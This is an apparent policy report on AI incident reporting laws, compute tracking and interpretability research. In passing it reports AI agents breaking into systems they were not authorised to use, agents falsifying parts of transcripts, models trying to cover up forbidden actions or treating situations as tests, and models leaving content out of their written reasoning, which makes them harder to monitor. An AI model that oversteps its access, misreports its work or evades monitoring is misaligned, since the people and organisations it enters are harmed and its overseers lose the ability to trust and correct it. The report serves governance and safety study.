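| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act and its code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations | Developers of frontier models | Providers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" |
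| What they report | Death or injury from stolen weights or loss of control, catastrophic harm, and some cases of a model deceiving its developer | Much the same list as California's | Serious cybersecurity breaches, disruption of critical infrastructure, deaths, and serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment |
| How fast | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury | 72 hours | 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
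| To whom | The state's Office of Emergency Services | An office in the state's Department of Financial Services | The EU's AI Office and national authorities |
| Status in December 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Due to take effect on January 1, 2027 | Duty in force since August 2025, with Commission enforcement since August 2026 |

A federal law like the one senators discussed in September would override both state laws.

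All these deadlines run from when a company learns of an incident or has good reason to believe it happened. Had they applied to the Medicare breach, a 15-day limit would have cut at least 14 of the 29 days between OpenAI's internal record and its email, and a 72-hour limit at least 26. Neither would have shortened the 54 days before that record. None of the three sets of AI rules requires a company to tell the organization its agents broke into, though other laws, such as those on data breaches, may.

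It isn't clear that the 2026 incidents would count as reportable. Nobody died or suffered physical injury at Hugging Face, so most of California's categories don't apply. The closest category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. METR found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. A lawyer could argue that the falsification qualifies, or that it fell short of catastrophic risk. The German wiki incident is even harder to classify. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* concludes that it doesn't clearly belong in any of the European categories.

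Current rules mostly leave out near misses, which are events that could have caused serious harm but didn't. A foundation could pay a small group of lawyers and engineers to draft a definition that doesn't depend on injuries. The definition "a model gained access to a system its task did not authorize" would cover the Hugging Face and Medicare cases, and a severity scale could separate them from cases where an agent opened the wrong folder.

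Companies also have to decide which events meet the legal definitions. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, staff assess a possible incident, investigate it, and then analyze whether the law requires a report. A follow-up review to record the lessons is optional. The company promises to meet legal deadlines, but investigating before deciding whether to report could cause delay.

California's law has two features that other governments could copy cheaply. Members of the public can report incidents to the state, which would have given the wiki researchers an official place to report theirs. From 2027, the state must also publish an anonymized annual summary, so other developers can learn something from the incidents without access to the individual reports.

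### Lessons from aviation, nuclear power and health

In December 1974, the crew of a TWA airliner misunderstood their approach to Washington's Dulles airport and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning other airlines.

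The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting program the following year. Pilots were wary of confessing mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licenses, so in 1976 NASA took over collecting the reports. NASA removes the names, and a pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty. This protection does not cover crimes or accidents. The NTSB uses its legal powers to investigate crashes and publishes its findings.

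The nuclear industry learned a similar lesson at Three Mile Island in 1979. Eighteen months earlier, a relief valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and confused operators had cut back the emergency cooling. An engineer at the reactor's manufacturer urged the company to warn its other customers, but the warning had not gone out when operators at Three Mile Island made the same mistake and part of the reactor core melted. American nuclear companies then founded an institute to share operating experience. The International Atomic Energy Agency also maintains a common scale for incidents. Mengesha values the scale because officials in different countries don't have to negotiate the meaning of words during a crisis.

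Under the International Health Regulations, governments must notify the World Health Organization within 24 hours of assessing that an outbreak could become an international emergency. But reporting can still harm the country that does it. When South Africa promptly announced the Omicron coronavirus variant in November 2021, other governments banned flights from southern Africa within days. A health minister elsewhere could reasonably have concluded that it was better to let another country report first.

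AI companies have a similar reason to hold back. Each group of cases OpenAI published brought it bad headlines, while a competitor that looked less carefully would have had less to publish. California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack on November 16, as the *Los Angeles Times* reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). Companies should face consequences when they harm others, but if every near miss they voluntarily report could become evidence against them, their lawyers will advise them to write less down.

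AI incident reporting could follow aviation, which uses confidential reports for near misses and public investigations for serious harm. Anonymity would be harder to protect, though. NASA, which collects the confidential aviation reports, can hide one pilot among many thousands, but only a handful of companies train frontier models, so a description of the model may be enough to identify its developer. An AI version would need to combine cases from several companies or leave out more detail, and either would make the reports somewhat less useful.

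### What each governance future would have added

Conditions in the summer of 2026 were roughly those of light regulation. Even without legal force, incident reports could help other developers check their own graders, victims repair their systems, and insurers adjust their prices. Reports, like tests, would be worth much less in Greenblatt's Plan E.

Strict licensing could have sped up detection, which was the longest delay in the Medicare case. An authority could make complete monitoring a condition of the license, send its own investigators, and delay a company's next model until they were satisfied with the fixes. But a license that covered only public release would not have covered either incident, because internal models caused both. The authority would also face a problem the FAA once had, because a company that fears losing its license will not volunteer its near misses. The confidential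 reports should therefore go to a separate body.

Under a treaty, the United States and China would need to tell an accident from an attack. Suppose an American AI agent entered a Chinese ministry's computers and the ministry heard about it three months later through a public inbox. Officials in Beijing might well assume the American government was responsible. The two countries would need a direct line between named officials, a shared severity scale, and logs that a developer could not alter without detection. They would also have to agree on the minimum a report must contain, because an exact account of what went wrong could expose a weakness or a training secret. A treaty between only these two countries would not have helped Australia.

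Today, with Europe enforcing rules and the United States relying on voluntary measures, the value of incident reporting depends partly on whether the AI Act exempts research, as some lawyers believe. A national project would probably classify its incidents, so outside developers would learn little from them. In MIRI's sabotage case, a state could prevent a war by quickly explaining what happened, but it would also reveal to its rivals where its program was vulnerable.

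Shared definitions and secure channels keep their value under light regulation, strict licensing or a treaty. A severity scale written for American companies could later appear in a license condition or a treaty, and a tested list of emergency contacts is useful whoever regulates AI. Naming companies publicly is a riskier investment. It gives them a reason to behave well when no regulator can punish them, but it could lead them to stop reporting to a confidential system that licensing or a treaty would later need. Reports can also give attackers instructions, so publishers should leave out the methods at least until the victims have repaired their systems.

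### Planning for failed prevention

Companies' safety policies are mostly about prevention, such as which test results would trigger stronger safeguards or stop a release. Mengesha argues that they neglect what companies, governments and infrastructure operators would do together if prevention failed. This is partly because a company that slows down or keeps emergency staff on standby pays the whole cost, while everyone shares the benefit. Uncertainty makes the problem worse. In experiments modeled on climate tipping points, players who did not know where the dangerous threshold was stopped contributing enough to avoid it, even though they understood the stakes and wanted to cooperate.

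Mengesha's remedy is a registry of if-then plans. A public authority would publish scenarios, such as an AI-assisted cyberattack that disables safety systems in biology laboratories. AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a plan stating what would make them act, what they would do, and what resources they had set aside. The authority would compare the plans to find gaps and conflicts. Those who filed good plans could receive lighter regulation or access to public computing, and a company might forfeit a bond if its trigger occurred and it did nothing.

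Before the Medicare breach, OpenAI could have filed a plan to phone the victim's head of security within 24 hours of discovering an intrusion by one of its agents, and Services Australia could have filed the number to call. These plans could have avoided most of the last 38 days of delay, but not the time OpenAI took to discover the breach.

The registry could fail in several ways, most of which Mengesha acknowledges. The scenarios could be too narrow to include the next crisis or too broad to prepare for. Companies could file impressive plans that they cannot or do not intend to carry out, and officials could mistake the filings for readiness. The companies might also influence the choice of scenarios. Rival states are unlikely to reveal their real thresholds, so Mengesha would begin with domestic or bilateral registries. The smallest useful version needs only a set of scenarios, some willing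 participants, a reviewer and regular exercises. A foundation could pay for a trial of this version without any new law. It should spend most of the money on the exercises, since they would expose plans that companies are not prepared to carry out.

RAND already runs exercises of this kind. Rich Girven reports that RAND's team had held 52 sessions, each using one of nine crisis scenarios, with more than 1,400 hours of participation. In a two-hour session, participants receive a briefing, advise the president, and then learn how the crisis has changed, usually for the worse. In the six runs of the "Two Moonshots" scenario, China announced a $200 billion push for artificial general intelligence while an American company claimed to have already achieved it. Participants wanted a credible way to check such technical claims and an established way of working with the leading labs.

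*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of another scenario, which began with a cyberattack on vehicles, robots and infrastructure that killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Participants' advice depended mainly on who they thought was responsible. An attack by China would call for military preparations against China, while an attack by a rogue AI would call for rapid cooperation with China, and the United States could hardly do both. A week later in the game, participants learned that uncontrolled AI agents had caused the attack and were spreading around the world.

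Participants judged some measures worth taking regardless of who was to blame, such as protecting critical infrastructure and isolating data centers that might be compromised. But they did not know which systems to disconnect first, or whether the government could shut down particular machines without shutting down everything. They thought the country had neither a detailed response plan nor the means to carry one out.

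These exercises are useful for finding missing plans but weak as forecasts. The designers set out to learn which capabilities and plans participants would want, and participants unsurprisingly asked for some. About two-thirds of the 50 people in the four runs were analysts from RAND or other research organizations, who may behave differently from officials in a real emergency. Still, the difficulty over attribution has since occurred in a real incident, on a much smaller scale. Hugging Face announced an intrusion on July 16, and OpenAI did not connect its own agents to it until July 20.

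### The case for resilience

Resilience is the ability to keep functioning through a failure and recover afterwards. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, written for RAND, Jackson (2026) argues that damaging AI incidents may become routine. Jackson builds on the sociologist Charles Perrow's view that some accidents are inevitable in complex, tightly connected systems, because nobody can foresee how small failures will combine. Companies are now adding fast, unpredictable AI agents to systems that already fit this description.

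Jackson presents resilience as a competitive advantage. A country's net gain from AI is the benefit minus the harm from accidents, so a country that adopts AI later but handles failures better could overtake the early leader. Resilience also becomes more valuable as incidents grow more severe and spread more easily. The measures are fairly ordinary. A utility keeps a way to run its equipment by hand, a company limits how many orders an agent can place in an hour, and a data center operator learns to stop one customer's agents without cutting off all the others. Jackson also proposes a national channel for the public to report AI misbehavior, modeled on the "See Something, Say Something" campaign against terrorism.

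Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan reach a similar conclusion from a different starting point in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They expect AI to be transformative but think the pace of its effects will depend more on human and organizational change than on technical capability. That would leave institutions some time to adapt. They call societal resilience the most neglected defense against AI risks and urge institutional reform.

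Much of this work would be useful under any AI law, because a hospital that can run without AI can keep treating patients when a model fails, however that model was regulated. The strongest reason for doubt is that such preparation may not help against superintelligence. Jackson's scenarios fall between abundance and catastrophe, and Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan do not assume that automated AI research ends in superintelligence. If Barnett and Scher are right that superintelligence built soon would escape control, backups such as manual water pumps would not save many people. Mengesha accepts that prevention should remain the priority against existential risk. Backup systems could still limit the damage from weaker agents and give governments time to stop them before they spread.

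Making a whole country's infrastructure resilient would cost far more than any foundation has, and the owners should pay for most of it. They may not do so if they expect failures to spread to them from less careful operators anyway. A funder could begin with one region, paying for a hospital, a water utility and a data center operator to practice responding to the same AI failure together, and then publish a response plan based on what they learned.

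## Assessing compute tracking

Incident reports arrive after something has gone wrong. A government that tracks compute can learn of a large AI project much earlier, sometimes while the data center is still being built.

Compute tracking can work because training a frontier model takes many thousands of specialized chips, and few companies make them. Nvidia, the American market leader, is far ahead of Huawei, China's biggest AI chip developer. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) expect Huawei to produce about 1/25 as much total computing power as Nvidia.

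Large numbers of chips are also hard to hide. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026), a study for the research group Epoch AI, used satellite images and public documents to examine a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia. The images showed that builders had demolished villages for it. The site has up to 286 megawatts of power for computing equipment, but only about 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2, the world's largest AI data center. Cottier and Bye expect the Huawei site to stay far behind until at least 2028.

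Cottier and Bye needed nobody's permission to make this estimate, so such work is useful under any regime. But satellite images don't show which chips are inside a building. For that, they relied partly on Huawei's own documents, and a government with something to hide would not publish such documents.

A compute register that starts late can still catch up. The world's total AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022 (Emberson, *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*). At that rate, a register that started with next month's chips and left out older ones would cover about 70% of the total after a year and 91% after two. Growth may be slowing, since the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024 (You, *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*). If the total grew at that rate, the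 register would cover 60% after a year and 84% after two.

### From the factory to the data center

Governments and researchers can keep five kinds of record:

| Record | What it can show | How someone could get around it |
|---|---|---|
| Chip sales | Who first bought the chips | The buyer ships them on |
| Chip location | Where a chip is now | The owner disconnects it, or moves it between inspections |
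| Data-center declarations | How much compute an operator has at each site | The operator leaves a site out |
| Cloud customer checks | Who is renting the chips | The customer hides behind another company |
| Training-run reports | How much compute went into a model | The developer undercounts |

The case of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power to Chinese firms, shows why sales records are not enough, since they don't show where chips are after the sale. Tang (2026), in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI technology*, reports that Megaspeed is suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Singapore investigated possible false declarations about servers that went to Malaysia and may then have gone somewhere else. The US Commerce Department opened its inquiry in 2024, and Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025. Johnson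 (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, cites reports of $12 billion in deals between the two companies. At an assumed $40,000 per chip, including its share of the server, that would be 300,000 chips.

A location check could show that a chip is within a certain distance of a known place. A server there sends the chip a message, and the chip sends back a reply that only it can sign. No signal can travel faster than light, which covers 300 kilometers in a millisecond, so a chip whose reply arrives within 10 milliseconds of the server's message must be within 1,500 kilometers, allowing for the round trip. If the server is in Kuala Lumpur, the chip isn't in mainland China. The owner can make a chip seem farther away by delaying its reply, but can't make it seem closer. Checking what the chip is computing would require other devices. A chip with no network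 connection can't reply at all, though a missing reply would be a good reason to send an inspector.

A company in Shanghai can rent chips in Malaysia, so knowing where a chip is doesn't show who is using it. A US rule that took effect on November 19 addresses this. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a license to send advanced chips to any overseas data center that provides "significant" computing power to companies based in China and other countries under US arms embargoes. Data centers must check who owns their customers.

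The limit is 12,000,000 units of "total processing performance", according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. The limit equals about 750 of Nvidia's H200 chips, which are powerful but not the company's newest. The rule counts linked data centers as one, so a customer can't avoid the limit by splitting an order between them. The customer could still rent from several unconnected sites, but training one large model that way would be much harder.

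### Calculating the size of a training run

Laws that apply to "large" training runs usually define them by the total number of arithmetic operations:

operations = chips × operations per second per chip × utilization × seconds

Utilization is the share of a chip's top speed that it achieves in practice, since chips spend much of their time waiting for data. Suppose a company trains a model on 100,000 chips for 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds). Each chip can do 10¹⁵ operations per second, roughly the speed of an H200, and utilization is 40%:

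100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁶ operations

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and the developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set the threshold for reports to the US government at 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. The run in the example is 31 times the EU threshold and three times the general US one.

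Some proposals set much lower limits. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a treaty at MIRI that would ban training above 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring. With the chips in the example, the four thresholds compare as follows:

| Threshold | Operations | Chips needed to reach it in 90 days |
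|---|---|---|
| US reporting rule of 2023 | 10²⁶ | 32,000 |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | 3,200 |
| Draft treaty, ban | 10²⁴ | 320 |
| Draft treaty, monitoring | 10²² | 3 |

DeepSeek-R1, the Chinese model whose success caused American technology shares to fall sharply in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, according to the figures Scher and colleagues use. That is below both the American and the European thresholds.

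The formula gives an inspector a useful upper bound. Even at 100% utilization, the 100,000 chips could not have done more than 7.8 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days. Totals near a threshold are more open to dispute. A developer can halve the calculated total by claiming a utilization of 20% instead of 40%, and a law also has to settle whether failed runs and later rounds of training count.

### Export control and forecasting under light regulation

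Without a licensing law or a treaty, Washington tracks compute mainly to keep advanced chips away from China. The records can be detailed. By May 11, the Commerce Department had approved the transfer of 879,868 Nvidia and AMD chips to companies with Chinese ties, out of more than 3.4 million requested, according to PBS News' *Bessent says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports to China* (2026). The 150,000 approved for Tencent could do about 4.7 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days. But approved chips are not always delivered, and Nvidia says it has stopped shipping H200s to China.

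Sales counts are also needed to enforce a January rule (Federal Register, 2026) that caps shipments of an approved chip to China and Macau at half the number shipped to American users. The rule also requires recipients to screen out unauthorized remote users.

Congress may soon require more tracking. Senators want to attach three bills to the annual defense bill. As Tang describes them, one would let Congress review licenses for chip sales to China, another would have the Commerce Department track chips, and the third would press allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to match American restrictions on Chinese chipmakers. Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026) reports that the first, the AI Overwatch Act, would also bar sales of chips in the class of Nvidia's Blackwell for at least 18 months. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense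 Bill* (2026) notes that Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed the bills for the first time on December 3. According to Faisal, his was the last approval they needed to join the package.

None of this is law yet, and the final text could still change. Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century, so the three bills have much better prospects than a separate AI law. But Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on November 20 that the right chip restrictions were already in place.

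The tracking bill, the Chip Security Act, would allow inspections, company attestations or location signals. The Semiconductor Industry Association called its requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster says staff at Nvidia, a member of the association, told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia has not said so in writing, so an independent test would be better evidence than either statement.

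Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the version of the bill a House committee passed in March refers to "periodic" inspections, which would give owners time to move chips before inspectors arrived. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the objection is surely right, and nuclear inspectors use short-notice visits for the same reason. The bill would also give the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement. It would cover only chips that leave the United States or move within a foreign country, so it would not cover a chip sent from an American factory to a data center in Texas.

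The second use under light regulation is forecasting, which needs no legal power. Sarma and colleagues found that compute trends help predict AI progress, and an insurer or a journalist can use Epoch AI's estimates as easily as an official can. Still, a safety funder should give compute tracking a fairly low score here. Export controls might protect an American lead that a careful company could use for safety work, but they don't make a careless American company more careful.

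### Two rules that disappeared

In September 2024, the Commerce Department proposed quarterly reports on large training runs. It had not finalized the proposal when President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. A grantee that had spent those months building software for the reports would have lost its only user.

The AI Diffusion Rule lasted even less time. The Biden administration issued it in January 2025 to set up worldwide licensing for advanced chips and control some model weights. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule but did not formally rescind it until last month. In between, companies could not be sure which older duties still applied. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump officials fear a loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwells* that officials feared Chinese firms had used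 overseas subsidiaries to buy banned Blackwell chips. On May 31 the Bureau of Industry and Security had to confirm that a 2023 license requirement still covered such subsidiaries, according to *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau headquartered* (2026).

A later administration could rescind last month's rule on remote access in the same way, without asking Congress. The House has passed a bill on remote access that would be harder to undo, but the Senate has not passed it.

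California's SB 53 uses the same compute threshold as Biden's executive order, which has since been revoked. Estimating the size of a training run also takes the same arithmetic under California or EU law. Someone who had learned to do it could therefore have found other work after the order ended, unlike the team with the reporting software. Before paying for any compute project, a board should ask what would still be useful if the government repealed the law the project was meant to serve.

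### Who needs a license and who is breaking a treaty

A licensing authority could use a compute threshold to decide which developers have to apply for a license. Compute is a crude measure of danger, but an official can calculate it before training starts, when there is no model to test. The authority could then save its expensive evaluations for the few developers above the threshold.

It could also catch omissions. If the company with 100,000 chips reported only one run of 10²⁴ operations in 90 days, that run would account for about 0.3% of what its chips could have done in that time, and the authority could ask about the rest. To do this, the authority would need a register of chips inside the United States, which the Chip Security Act would not create.

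Under a treaty, compute tracking is nearly indispensable, because neither side would trust the other's account of what it was training. In the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, the United States and China lead a coalition that finds existing AI chips, consolidates them in monitored facilities and tracks new ones as they leave the factory. To find the chips, governments would combine sales records, mandatory reports, electricity data, intelligence, surprise inspections and whistleblowers. Inspectors would then have to determine whether the chips were running existing models or training new ones.

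The chips have to move because the limits are so low. A satellite can find a site like Horinger, but 320 chips are harder to spot because they would fit in 40 servers in one large room and draw less than half a megawatt. If the chips stayed scattered among thousands of owners, no inspection agency could monitor them all.

Even if Plan A is right that states could declare about 99% of the relevant compute, the missing 1% may not be small. If the world had ten million chips like those in the example, which is a low figure, 1% would be 100,000 chips, as many as in the whole training run above. Those chips could train a frontier model if they were together in one hidden building, but not if they were scattered among small owners.

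Rodriguez and Cox also give Kokotajlo's argument that a covert project using smuggled chips couldn't keep pace with the open projects. The argument works for Plan A because the open projects keep advancing for years. Under the halt that Scher and colleagues want, nobody else would be advancing, so even a slow secret project could get ahead. The value of finding the last 1% of chips therefore depends on which treaty is adopted.

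### How long counting chips will work

The compute needed to reach a given capability falls as researchers improve their algorithms. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that it halved about every eight months for language models. At that rate, it would fall by a factor of about 23 over a three-year grant. A model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would then take about 4.4 × 10²⁴, less than half the European threshold. Training it in 90 days would require 1,400 chips instead of 32,000.

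Legislators can lower a compute threshold to keep up, but each cut brings more small companies and harmless models under the rules. Scher and colleagues would also restrict research into better algorithms, using interviews and whistleblowers to check compliance. Checking this would be far harder than counting chips, and they concede in the published version of their paper (Scher and colleagues, 2026) that new development methods could weaken the agreement.

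A training threshold also leaves out the computing that happens when people use a model. A company could train a model just below the limit, then improve its results by letting it work longer on each problem or by running thousands of copies. One remedy is to regulate a company's total compute instead of individual training runs. Kokotajlo suggests a rule that would reserve, for example, 80% of a company's compute for serving customers and leave 20% for research. Enforcing such a rule would require good records of how many chips the company has, which would make tracking more valuable. Someone would also have to check what the chips were doing.

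Downloadable models are a harder problem. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10²⁴ operations to train, five times what the draft treaty would allow, but anyone who has downloaded it can run it on a single high-end chip. Counting chips might have revealed the training run, but it can't undo the downloads.

Barnett and Scher warn that AI projects are easy to see only while frontier training needs many thousands of chips. Smuggling matters more as the number of chips needed falls. If Megaspeed did buy 300,000 chips, 1% of them (3,000 chips) would nearly reach the European threshold in 90 days, and three years of algorithmic progress would make the same chips much more dangerous. Compute tracking is probably worth funding with this grant and perhaps the next one, but a board should not expect it to work for decades unless a treaty also slows research.

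### Privacy, secrecy and power

A register of chips and buildings contains little personal information. Cloud checks are more intrusive, because they identify customers and may require the data center to know what those customers are doing. The November rule applies only above roughly 750 chips, so it doesn't affect a student who rents eight. But it exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those online shops use, and a data center can't apply that exemption without finding out what its customer runs. Three chips could reach the draft treaty's monitoring threshold, so even a small university lab would need approval for some of its work.

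Companies object that chip counts reveal their plans to competitors. A regulator could keep individual figures confidential and publish only totals, after a delay of some months. This would work less well between rival states, and Scher and colleagues accept that verification could leak sensitive information. In MIRI's sabotage scenario, an accurate list of data centers would also show attackers what to target, although satellites already reveal the largest sites.

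Concentration of power is the most serious of the three objections. A government that knew where every chip was could threaten to cut off a company that displeased it. The usual safeguards are to keep the register separate from the licensing office, let companies appeal to a court, and design location checks that cannot switch a chip off. Outside engineers could test whether the checks have that ability. But no court stands above the United States and China, and the council that governs the draft treaty would at first have only those two members. Scher and colleagues admit that their plan creates some authoritarian risk, though they think the present course carries more. Someone who doubts that superintelligence is close could reasonably reject the treaty's powers as too dangerous but still support a register for licensing.

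Beijing has its own objections. China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over suspected tracking features in its H20 chip, and a year later Beijing denounced the American chip bills as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). A location check that American engineers designed to catch Chinese buyers would need changes before China accepted it as a treaty tool. At a minimum, Chinese engineers should be able to examine the design.

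Governments and chipmakers can pay for the registers and the location software. A foundation would get more for its money by funding public estimates of chips and data centers, which cost little and require no legislation. It could also hire independent engineers to try to fool the location checks and publish the failures. Finally, it could fund a common format for chip records that would work for an export office, a licensing authority or a foreign inspector. The format should cover chips that never leave the United States, because licensing authorities and foreign inspectors could not do their jobs without those records.

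## Assessing interpretability research

A chip register can show how much compute went into a model, but not what the model learned. Interpretability researchers try to find that out from the model's activations, the long lists of numbers it computes between reading a prompt and producing each word. If a behavioral test shows that a model gave a false answer, the model's activations might show whether it also represented the true one, which would help to tell a lie from a mistake.

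Interpretability researchers are working toward three products. The most ambitious is a full account of a model's mechanisms, covering all its components and how they combine to produce behavior. Partial tools have much narrower uses, such as describing one activation in words or flagging a single property like deception. Monitors in daily use apply such tools automatically to a company's real traffic, so they have to be inexpensive to run and raise few false alarms.

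A full account is difficult partly because components that look alike can do different jobs. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes a model that answered "green" to a question about the color of grass while two internal features associated with green were active. Suppressing one changed the answer to "red", but suppressing the other changed nothing because it mainly concerns the numerical codes programmers use for colors. The researchers then gave Claude Opus 4.7 ten groups of similar features and asked which feature in each group would change an answer. On a scale where 0 is perfect and random guessing scores about 0.5, Claude scored 0.446 with the usual feature descriptions and 0.355 with extra information about what each feature connects to.

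### Turning activations into text

The natural language autoencoder is a partial tool that Anthropic researchers introduced in May. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, build it from two modified copies of the model they want to study:

1. They run the original model on some text and record its activation at one word, from a layer in the middle or later part of the network.
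2. They insert this activation into a fixed prompt for the first copy, the verbalizer, which writes a few short paragraphs describing it.
3. They give only the description to the second copy, the reconstructor, which turns it back into a list of numbers.
4. They compare these numbers with the original activation. Training rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that lead to a close match, and adjusts the reconstructor to make the match closer.

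Copies that start this process without preparation produce nonsense, so the researchers first train both on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5. They measure the result as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average squared error) / (average squared distance of activations from their mean)

Guessing the average activation every time scores 0, and a perfect reconstruction scores 1. The summaries alone bring the score to about 0.3 or 0.4, and full training raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

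A high score does not prove that a description is true, since the formula does not require the text to make sense to a person. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) notes that the score compares only the directions of the two activations, not their lengths. Dubach (2026) points out in *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* that the style of the text comes partly from the examples used in training. A description that reads like an inner monologue is therefore weak evidence that the model has one.

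Fraser-Taliente and colleagues needed other ways to check the descriptions. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 was about to end a rhyming line with "rabbit", and the description mentioned rabbits before the model had written the line. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" throughout the description and changed related words as well. They then used the reconstructor to convert the change into numbers, which they added to the model's activation. The model switched to "mouse" or "house" about half the time.

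A more practical check came from a fault in early versions of Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The descriptions suggested that the model was treating the user as a native Russian speaker well before it wrote any Russian. This led the researchers to training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the answers in the original language. Engineers can fix a fault like that under any regulatory regime.

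### Where the descriptions fail

The tool also helps catch models that treat a situation as a test without saying so. Dubach reports that the descriptions showed signs of this in 26% of transcripts from a software benchmark, but in less than 1% of real conversations with Claude. Nobody can directly observe whether a model has recognized a test, but the signs became rarer when Anthropic's researchers rewrote the tests to be more realistic.

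In another experiment, AI agents tried to find out why a deliberately misaligned model was misbehaving. According to Dubach, agents with the tool succeeded 12 to 15% of the time, four to five times as often as with the comparison methods. That is a large improvement, but the agents still failed in most attempts.

The descriptions often contain false details, such as a king who does not appear in a text about his dynasty. Anthropic's researchers therefore look for themes that recur across neighboring words. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) reduced the false claims by adding a short final round of training in which an AI judge rewarded true statements. When they used the judge throughout training, the descriptions became vague. They also found that longer training in general improved the reconstruction score but made the tool worse at some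 auditing tasks.

In one test, Bazzani and Mossing looked at something close to what an incident investigator would want to know. They showed a small model 30 multiple-choice questions with the right option marked, then one with a wrong option marked. When the model answered wrongly, they asked whether the mark had caused the error. Neither longer training nor a better version of the tool improved the answers much. They cite another team's finding that several ways of reading activations, including this one, were no better than reading the transcript at predicting how changing a prompt would affect a model's behavior. The missing information may not be in the activations. An investigator can use the descriptions to form a theory, but should test it by running the model again under different conditions.

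### Why the leading teams changed direction

Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, describe how Google DeepMind's interpretability team turned from trying to fully reverse-engineer models to working on problems whose solutions it can measure on current ones.

*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 3, 2026) describes a similar change at Anthropic. The team has moved from trying to understand a model's mechanisms fully to work likely to help safety either immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Full understanding has proved difficult, while translating activations into text is proving tractable. The company also needs answers sooner than full understanding could provide them. Its models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know why. Alignment training often fails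 to carry over to new situations, so the team also wants to predict the effects of a given kind of training. Tools that turn activations into text now underlie some of Anthropic's production monitors, but the team does not yet consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defense.

Lindsey also expects overseers to learn less from what models write. Many monitors rely on the reasoning a model writes before it answers. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (July 2025), Korbak, Balesni and colleagues recommended investing in this kind of monitoring but warned that it might be fragile. OpenAI researchers then found in *Monitoring Monitorability* that most models were fairly easy to monitor and that reinforcement learning had done little to make them harder to monitor.

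On December 2, 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that several properties that make models monitorable are weakening. Some are weakening faster than AISI's researchers expected, according to the technical report, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026).

According to AISI figures in a Chinese news report, ifeng Tech's *AI Learns "Mental Arithmetic"* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve, without writing down any steps, problems that would take a strong competition math student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about six minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their written reasoning when told to, although they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI did not measure how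 often models leave content out without being told to.

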